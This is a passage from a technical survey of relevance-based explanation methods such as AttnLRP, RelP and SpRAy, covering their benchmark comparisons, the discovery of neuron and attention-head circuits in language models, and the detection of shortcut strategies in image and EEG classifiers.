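### The 2024 comparison of AttnLRP with other methods

Achtibat and colleagues used the area between the curves when they introduced AttnLRP in 2024. They ran the test on 3,200 ImageNet photographs with the image transformer ViT-B-16, and on film reviews and Wikipedia articles with Llama 2 7B. For images they set pixels to zero, and for text they set a token's whole embedding to zero. The scores are in units of the logit, so only scores within a column are comparable:

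| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

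KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, was too slow for them to run on the language model.

AttnLRP came first in every column, but on images it used the γ-rule, whereas the original CP-LRP used the ε-rule. Giving CP-LRP the γ-rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and then switching to AttnLRP added only 0.13. AttnLRP with the ε-rule throughout scored 2.79. The γ-rule therefore accounts for more than 90% of the gain from 2.53 to 6.19, whichever change is made first. On two larger image transformers, AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP with the γ-rule was 0.20 and 0.07.

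Achtibat and colleagues also used the perturbation test to choose the rules and the values of γ. The image scores therefore show how well LRP can do after tuning for this test, and the same settings may score lower on another model. The researchers tuned several of the competing methods too, including the gradient-weighted rollout.

The language results are better evidence for the new attention rules because both versions of LRP used the ε-rule in those experiments. On Wikipedia, replacing CP-LRP's treatment of attention with AttnLRP's raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49. Also applying the half rule to the gated MLPs raised it to 10.93, so nearly half of the total improvement came from the MLP change. The gradient-weighted rollout also beat CP-LRP on Wikipedia, with a score of 9.79, but not on film reviews.

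### Finding the answer in a passage

In the same paper, Achtibat and colleagues ran a different kind of test on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which annotators marked the answer. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, explained the answer tokens, and checked whether the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer. They also measured overlap, the number of tokens that both have positive relevance and lie in the marked answer, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.

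| Method | Mixtral 8x7B, top token in answer | Overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top token in answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 50% | 0.40 | 91% | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 96% | 0.72 | 94% | 0.84 |
| AtMan | 86% | 0.83 | 88% | 0.80 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 91% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.53 |

AtMan suppresses tokens in the attention weights and measures the effect on the output. On Mixtral, its heatmaps overlapped the annotated answers better than AttnLRP's did, although its top token was less often correct. But in the perturbation test on Wikipedia, AtMan scored only 3.31, while AttnLRP scored 10.93. Good agreement with annotated answers in one task is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will identify what a model uses in another.

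CP-LRP's 50% on Mixtral is also a harsh measure of the method, because its developers had not given rules for gated MLPs or for the routers in mixture-of-experts models. Achtibat and colleagues extended it to these layers by treating the gates as constants. Replacing only the attention rule raised the share of correct top tokens from 50% to 70%. Adding the rule for gated MLPs raised it to 78%, and adding the rule for routers raised it to 96%. More than half of the gap came from layers that the original CP-LRP did not cover.

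### Subject–verb agreement

Arras and colleagues built a larger benchmark from English grammar. In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", a model has to choose "are" over "is" because the subject is "keys". The researchers collected about 29,000 examples from natural text and used a grammatical parser to find the subject of each verb. For every verb that a model predicted correctly, they computed a contrastive explanation, starting from the difference between the logits of the right and wrong forms, and checked which words received the relevance.

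The main competitor to LRP in this benchmark was ALTI-Logit, a method from 2023. A logit is a sum of terms from the attention parts and MLPs of every block. ALTI-Logit divides each attention term among the tokens attended to, holding the attention weights and normalization scale constant, as CP-LRP does. Above the first layer, those tokens' vectors already contain information from other tokens, so the method multiplies contribution matrices across layers to trace each share back to the input. It does not trace the MLP terms. If 6 units of a logit came from attention and 4 from MLPs, ALTI-Logit would divide only the 6 among the input tokens, while LRP would also pass the 4 back through the MLPs.

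This table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject:

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 77.5% | 68.8% | – | 77.5% | 8.0% |
| BERT large | 64.1% | 56.0% | – | 55.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 70.5% | 73.8% | 86.7% | 59.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 82.3% | 88.5% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.4% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
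| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.5% | 74.7% | 61.4% | 27.5% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit has no entries for BERT because BERT normalizes its vectors after each attention layer and MLP, not before, so the method would need a substantial redesign to handle it.

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama 3 and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. On BERT base, AttnLRP only tied with the size of the plain gradient, and the gradient was slightly ahead under a measure based on the rank of the subject. Gradient×input did little better than chance on GPT-2. The best method for one model family may not be best for another. In a heatmap from Llama 3.2, ALTI-Logit gave much of the relevance to the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which may partly explain why it did worse there.

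The choice of measure also changes the result. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit ranked the subject highest, but CP-LRP put a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject (on GPT-2 small, 37% compared with 34%). Arras and colleagues also tried a measure based on the assumption that relevance should be positive on the subject and zero or negative everywhere else. All the LRP variants did worse than random scores by this measure, and the researchers concluded that the assumption was wrong.

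The quality of the annotation also affects the scores. An earlier benchmark by ALTI-Logit's developers marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 in that benchmark and 0.81 in the corrected one. The score averages the reciprocal of the subject's rank, so it is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The parser used by Arras and colleagues can still make mistakes, but these affect all methods alike.

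### Faithfulness and plausibility

The question-answering and agreement tests measure plausibility, or how well a heatmap matches what people expect. A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful to what the model uses. For example, the parser that found the subjects would get a perfect score on the agreement benchmark if we used its output as a heatmap, even though that output doesn't depend on the language model.

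A faithful heatmap can also look implausible. The best result in the agreement benchmark was CP-LRP on GPT-2 XL, where only 41% of the positive relevance fell on the subject. Some of the rest may be noise, but a model can have good reasons to use other words. In "These keys to the cabinet are missing", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural. A model can correctly rely on that word, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight it. The annotation is most reliable in sentences where only the subject indicates the verb's number, as in "The keys to the cabinet are missing".

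Foundation models can also answer from what they learned in pretraining. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that a model may produce plausible text from memory even after the supporting passage is removed. In one of the SQuAD examples, Mixtral answered "France". AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to "France" in the passage, while CP-LRP assigned the most to "Normandy". The benchmark counts only "France" as correct, but a model that already knows where Normandy is could well rely on "Normandy". Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly assumes the model uses only the marked answer, and they treat its results as indicating a trend.

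Basu and Chakraborty tested whether heatmaps that overlapped more with the words people had marked as reasons also did better against random tokens in the removal test. The correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04 for every GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral model they tested. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but a strong link is unlikely.

Judging heatmaps by plausibility can mislead anyone searching for Clever Hans strategies. A faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognized horses by a watermark would have to place the relevance on the watermark, but a benchmark that used the horse's outline as ground truth would mark that heatmap as wrong.

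## Tracing relevance to neurons, attention heads and circuits

LRP's backward pass gives a relevance score to every neuron and attention head it crosses on its way to the input. In the two-input network, h1 had a relevance of 4 and h2 a relevance of 2 before either input had a score. A heatmap shows only the input scores, but the intermediate scores can show which internal steps mattered. For the classifier that recognized horses by a watermark, a heatmap shows that the watermark mattered, and the hidden neurons' scores can show which neurons detect it.

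These scores include indirect effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* points out that the term a head or MLP adds directly to the logit leaves out whatever later layers do with its output, so it reveals little about early layers. Relevance travels back through the later layers, so an early component's score includes its contribution through them. For the same reason, we can't add up relevance across layers. In the small network, the 6 units of relevance in the hidden layer and the 6 at the inputs are the same relevance at two stages of the calculation.

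### Heads, concepts and single neurons

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to rank the attention heads of translation models. Only a few heads had high relevance, and many of these had a recognizable function, such as attending to the neighboring word, following a grammatical relation or attending to the rarest word in the sentence. They then removed heads using a learned mask, a method separate from LRP. An English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, after they removed 38 of its 48 encoder heads.

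A ranking shows that a unit matters but not what it responds to. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this in two steps. The first step restricts the backward pass to chosen units. When relevance reaches their layer, the method sets the relevance of all other units in it to zero and continues to the input. In the two-input network, this separates the relevance of 2 that x1 receives through h1 from the −2 it receives through h2, which cancel in the ordinary heatmap.

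The second step collects the inputs on which the unit had the highest relevance, and a person looks for what they have in common. Earlier work usually collected the inputs on which a unit had the highest activation. The two sets can differ because a unit can be very active on an image without affecting the output being explained.

Achtibat and colleagues brought this approach to language models in the AttnLRP paper. They ranked the MLP neurons of Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on a prompt that the model completed with "Arctic". One of the neurons supporting this answer responded to text about cold. When they changed the activations of selected neurons, the model gave a different answer. Changing a neuron and rerunning the model tests its effect directly, which a relevance score calculated from one forward pass does not, but a single prompt can't show how often the two methods agree.

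Inspecting examples by hand is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. SemanticLens, a method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues published in 2025, automates much of this work. It collects the inputs that best represent each unit, passes them through a second foundation model such as CLIP, and uses the resulting vectors to place the unit on a map of meanings. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, a user can search for units with a word such as "watermark" and then use relevance scores to see which predictions depend on them. The second model limits how much detail the map can show. If CLIP represents two textures as nearly identical, the units that detect them will look alike on the map.

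### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching is the usual way to measure what an internal component does. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and chooses a number to track, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". The model runs on both prompts. It then runs on the first prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. The component's effect is the resulting change in the tracked number L:

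effect(n) = L(original prompt, with n replaced) − L(original prompt)

Patching requires a separate forward pass for each component. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, has 229,376 MLP neurons, so patching them all takes that many passes for a single pair of prompts, and more if we treat each token position separately.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the tracked number:

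effect(n) ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. But its estimates assume that the gradient stays the same between the original activation and the replacement value, and they are affected by the noise in deep networks' gradients.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula and replace the gradient. LRP's score for a component can be written as its activation times a coefficient ρ, which collects everything the propagation rules did above that component. Relevance patching, or RelP, uses this coefficient:

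effect(n) ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ρ

If the replacement value is zero, the RelP score is the component's relevance with the sign reversed. RelP takes as much compute as attribution patching.

RMSNorm shows how the substitution can help and how it can hurt. Take the vector (3, 4) from the earlier example and track its first entry after normalization, which is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Then replace one entry at a time with zero:

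| Replaced entry | True change | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3 → 0) | −0.85 | −0.54 | −0.85 |
| Second (4 → 0) | +0.57 | +0.54 | 0 |

Holding the scale constant at 3.54 is exact for the first entry, because an entry of zero stays zero at any scale, but it misses the second entry's effect entirely. RelP is therefore useful when a component acts mainly through the content it adds, and when everything above the component badly distorts the gradient.

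### Testing RelP against real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to" and has to continue with "Anna". The team built 100 pairs of prompts in which the two people swap roles and tracked the difference between the logits of the two names. They then calculated the correlation between the estimated and true effects for three kinds of activation: the residual stream, the outputs of the attention layers and the outputs of the MLPs. In each cell, the first figure is for attribution patching and the second for RelP:

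| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
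| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates correlated with activation patching results at only 0.006, compared with 0.956 for RelP. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching's gradient-based estimates were particularly poor for the first MLP, which works almost like a second embedding table and which a linear approximation fits poorly.

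For attention outputs, the gradient estimate was already good in most models, and RelP added little. In GPT-2 Small, RelP was slightly worse. The team used special rules for normalization, activation functions and gated MLPs but not for attention, so relevance passed through the attention layers as an ordinary gradient. They suggest that better rules for attention could help.

RelP may be less accurate on larger models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. These are better than the alternative's, but a researcher who picked components by such scores would miss some important ones. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since estimates that were all double the true values would still reach 1.0.

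### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers use such scores to find circuits, small sets of components that together account for a particular behavior. Many have avoided using single neurons as the components because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and use those features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used both neurons and dictionary features to study verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the behavior, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The circuits found with RelP were about as good as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and required a fraction of the computation.

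*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons have been unfair to neurons. Earlier work used the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, but the MLP's last matrix mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons into each entry. The neurons are the activations just before that matrix, where the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, using these activations instead, with no other change, made agreement circuits about 100 times smaller.

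The team used four types of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", with 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts per type. They scored every neuron, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. First they replaced all neurons outside the circuit with their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb as strongly. Then they replaced only the neurons in the circuit and checked whether the preference disappeared. With integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than dictionary features. RelP closed the gap. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect result on both tests. This version of RelP freezes the attention weights, as CP-LRP does.

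These 200 neurons are a tiny fraction of the model's neurons, but they are not the whole mechanism. The test covered only MLP neurons, and some other component has to carry the subject's number to the verb's position. The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. When the team traced which neurons influenced which, they needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce 80% of the behavior. Neurons have a practical advantage over dictionary features, since there is no extra network to train and no part of the activation that a dictionary fails to reproduce.

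### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper looks at the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which seems to need two steps. A model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. An earlier study of a different model had used dictionary features to find the intermediate step.

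Arora and colleagues applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Each already had an automatically written description, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups that matched the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

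They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. One neuron in the "say a capital" group was so influential that the researchers tested it on all 50 questions in the dataset. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases.

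This is good evidence that the model represents Texas on the way to Austin, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not lead to another state's capital when the "Texas" neurons are suppressed. It is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole. The researchers selected 23 of 257 neurons by hand, after seeing which groups the earlier study had found, and chose a separate factor for each group. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and their role is unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

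### A circuit that changes while behavior stays the same

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released many intermediate versions. They used RelP to identify candidate neurons, then tested them with interventions.

The tests measure the gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. In the finished model the average gap was 3.48. Replacing the proposed circuit's activations with average values lowered it to 0.76, so the circuit was responsible for (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% of the gap. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the opposite sentence, which has "keys" instead of "key", moved the gap to −2.29. Swapping the whole sentence would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit produced 83% of the full reversal.

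This circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns and are about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. The head carries this signal to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb, some of them in the wrong direction. The circuit worked nearly as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with figures of 73% and 82%, but failed on sentences with an added adverb.

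The team found part of this circuit with RelP, added some neurons that they had identified by other methods, and then removed those that made little difference. They describe the circuit as one of several routes, since a second head carries a weaker version of the signal.

The circuit kept changing long after the model had learned the task. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, and its accuracy changed little after that (99.0% then, 94.8% at the end). At first, two heads in the last layer carried the signal. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and many of the neurons had switched to the route through it. The set of three most important heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in each of ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random starting points.

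### Whether a circuit describes the task

Removing the circuits described above impairs the behavior, which shows that they are causally important. Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this is not enough. If a circuit describes how a model does a task, most of its parts should recur across examples of that task, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. A computer needs its power supply for everything it does, but the power supply doesn't explain how the computer adds.

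They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. They scored units with both RelP and a version of integrated gradients, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units and once with single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. Units in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task.

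Specificity here is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. A difference near zero means that removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy about as much, on average.

| Units | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
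| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur but are barely task-specific, since they consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits found with integrated gradients shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

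Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific, but few of their neurons recur. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and neurons too fine to describe the task in general. In Gemma 2 2B, dictionary features behaved much like neurons, so they did not solve the problem.

The low figure for neurons conflicts less with the agreement circuits than it seems to. A tenth of the neurons in Llama 3.2 3B is about 23,000, and most of these probably contribute very little to any one answer, so it is not surprising that they vary. If 4.5% of them recur, that is still about 1,000 neurons, several times the size of the agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the recurring neurons also considerably worsened performance in most tasks. But reuse was far lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size tested, down to the top 1%, and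 removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not change accuracy.

More troublingly, Li and Subramani found that the choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For whole components, the circuits found by RelP and integrated gradients on the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while those that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Anyone who presents a circuit as the model's way of doing something should check whether a second method finds it too.

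### Learning which components matter

All these methods calculate scores by a fixed formula, which does not guarantee that the ranking will hold up when someone removes the components. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a mask to optimize the ranking directly for that test. Each component has a learned score, and each training step draws a random budget k, the number of components to keep. The method adds the same constant to every score and applies a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the constant so that the weights add up to k.

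With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component then mixes its own activation with its activation on the other prompt, in proportion to its weight. Training raises the scores of the components that most help to preserve the original answer. Because the budget varies, a single training run ranks the components for circuits of every size, with each circuit contained in the next larger one.

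The paper compares methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of tasks and models. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with their activations from the other prompt, and measures what fraction of the model's logit difference remains. Its main score is the average of this fraction over circuit sizes, and a random ranking gets about 0.25. A second score, compactness, counts how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and puts more weight on small circuits. These are the averages for whole heads and MLP blocks on the benchmark's validation data:

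| Method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, attention weights not frozen | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Learned mask | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The learned mask scored best on both measures, but its large lead on the main score should be interpreted cautiously. The whole model scores 1 by definition, so the mask's average of 2.06 means that its circuits favored the right answer about twice as strongly as the model does. Circuits can score above 1 by leaving out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Omitting these components is useful for steering a model, but an explanation of the model's actual behavior should include them. On compactness, where exaggerating the model's preference brings no benefit, the mask was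 only slightly ahead of integrated gradients and AttnLRP.

RelP did much worse here than in its original test, partly because of how attention was treated. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the version with frozen attention weights scored 0.25, no better than chance. The original test did not freeze them, and the version without freezing scored 1.41 here. AttnLRP, which shares relevance between the attention weights and the values, scored 1.40 and was much more reliable across the other tasks. These results clearly support passing relevance through the attention weights when ranking heads and MLP blocks. But the earlier study of neuron circuits found RelP to be the best attribution method on the same benchmark, so the ranking of methods depends on how the comparison is set up.

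For studying a task, the learned mask takes about as much compute as LRP. The mask needs about 500 backward passes in total, and LRP needs one per example. The mask must be trained on paired prompts and gives one ranking for the whole task, whereas LRP explains each output separately and works on a single unpaired prompt.

The single-neuron comparison covered four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The mask's main score averaged about 6.2, compared with 1.6 for AttnLRP. Their compactness scores were close, at 0.56 and 0.54, and integrated gradients scored higher than both, at 0.60. This comparison did not include RelP, although RelP had produced its smallest circuits with single neurons.

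## From single heatmaps to strategies across a dataset

A heatmap explains one prediction, but a prediction strategy is a pattern across many predictions. A shortcut is easy to miss when only some inputs contain the cue it relies on. If a misleading cue appears in 2% of images, someone who inspects 50 randomly chosen heatmaps has a 36% chance of never seeing it. Someone who inspects 1,000 would see it about 20 times, but might not notice what those 20 heatmaps have in common.

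Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find patterns in the heatmaps of a whole dataset. The method groups similar heatmaps, and a person then inspects the groups.

### How SpRAy sorts heatmaps

The analysis usually covers one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all heatmaps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
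3. Link each heatmap to the few others that differ least from it. The number of links grows with the logarithm of the number of images, so 400 images need about six links each.
4. Work out how many separate groups the links form, and assign each heatmap to a group.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group, and decide what they have in common.

To find the groups, SpRAy uses spectral clustering, which gives the method its name. It records the links in a matrix W, where w_ij is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if not, and computes

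L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix containing each heatmap's number of links. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose three heatmaps all link to one another, and two others link only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups.

Groups in real data are rarely this separate. If a link with a weight of 0.1 joined the two groups, the second eigenvalue would rise to about 0.08, while the third would stay near 2. A jump like this between eigenvalues, called an eigengap, shows how many groups there are even when a few weak links connect them. An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns the heatmaps to groups, using the eigenvectors of L as coordinates. Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the result in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together.

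Researchers can use SpRAy without first guessing what the shortcut might be. But it only detects similarities between heatmaps, so a person still has to recognize the cue and judge whether it is relevant to the task.

### The source tag on horse photographs

The best-known result concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of objects. The model that recognized horses by a watermark was a Fisher vector classifier trained on this benchmark. This older type of model summarizes small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues took a neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection, fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC, and compared the two models. The network had a higher mean average precision overall, at 72.1% compared with 60.0%, but the two were almost equal on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

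SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. In the remaining two, it lay near the bottom edge of the photograph, on a source tag from the website that had supplied the picture. These two groups represent a single strategy, which SpRAy split because some photographs were upright and others wide. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed it when the benchmark was set up.

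The neural network's heatmaps formed one connected group, and so did the photographs. Clustering the photographs directly would therefore not have isolated the tag, which covers only a few pixels.

To test whether the tag mattered, the team edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. Over the whole test set, the classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones.

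Success rates alone would not have shown which model relied on the hurdles, because both models recognized horses more often in photographs with hurdles. The heatmaps show that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on them. The network's relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees, which appear in a characteristic pose when photographed from in front of a hurdle.

### The padding around aeroplanes

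The aeroplane heatmaps are better evidence for SpRAy than the source tag, which the researchers had already found by inspecting heatmaps by hand. They had also inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing odd about aeroplanes. SpRAy then isolated a small group of aeroplane heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

The network accepts only square images, so the software padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this padding usually produces smooth blue strips, and the network had learned to treat such strips as a sign of an aeroplane.

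The team tested this by filling the space in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", random noise the most and a uniform sky blue the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, uniform strips of a suitable color raised the score. The network did use the shortcut, but it still recognized aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves.

Pretraining thus gave only limited protection against shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network did not rely on the source tag because it had already learned from ImageNet what horses and similar animals look like. It still learned a new shortcut during fine-tuning, from a step that most developers would consider routine.

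### Software for whole datasets

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open packages for this kind of analysis. Zennit, the PyTorch library, computes the heatmaps. CoRelAy lets users build an analysis pipeline from separate steps, which for SpRAy are shrinking, linking and clustering. ViRelAy is a web application for browsing the original data together with the heatmaps and the results. With these packages, researchers don't have to open heatmaps one by one, but they still have to interpret each group themselves.

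### When a pattern counts as a shortcut

A group of similar heatmaps is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it takes two more checks. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish these checks in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of explanation methods for tissue images. The first, causal validity, is whether changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction. The second, causability, is whether the explanation makes sense to an expert and agrees with established medical knowledge. An explanation can pass either check and fail the other.

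Editing the horse photographs settled whether the model used the line of text, which was obviously not part of the horse. Unexpected signals in scientific data are harder to interpret. If a model of brain activity relies on one, it may be an artifact of the recording or something that neuroscientists have not yet discovered. Altering the model's input can show that the model uses the signal, but finding out where the signal comes from requires an experiment on people.

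### Eye signals in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to LaBraM, an EEG transformer with 5.8 million parameters pretrained on 2,500 hours of recordings. They compared three setups: fine-tuning the whole model, training only a classifier on top of it, and training the same architecture from scratch.

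They trained most setups five times, because the same architecture can learn different strategies from the same data. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues had shown in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) how varied these strategies can be for a single input. They drew many plausible sets of weights for a small image classifier, explained its output for one picture of trousers with each set, and sorted the explanations using SpRAy, which found seven groups.

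A four-second EEG window with 64 electrodes and 800 time points gives 51,200 relevance scores per decision. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues combined these scores over time and over all test windows into one score per electrode, rather than clustering them, and compared the resulting maps between training runs.

Combining scores this way makes the maps readable but loses information. On their best movement model, the team replaced the electrodes' signals with an average signal, starting with the most relevant electrode, and measured how far the output moved toward the opposite decision. The average shift over ten steps was 0.80 with a separate LRP ranking for each window, 0.39 with a single LRP ranking for all windows, and 0.05 with random rankings. With gradient×input, the shift was 0.34 for separate rankings and 0.10 for a single ranking.

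The team first tested the method on heartbeat detection, a task with a known answer. The heart's electrical field leaks into EEG recordings, most strongly at the electrodes closest to the heart. The fine-tuned models reached 75% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%), and in every run the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode nearest the heart.

They then used a public dataset in which people closed their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, when a target appeared on that side of a screen. The models had to tell left from right for people who were not in the training data. Only two of the five fine-tuned runs reached balanced accuracies above 70%. The others mostly did little better than guessing.

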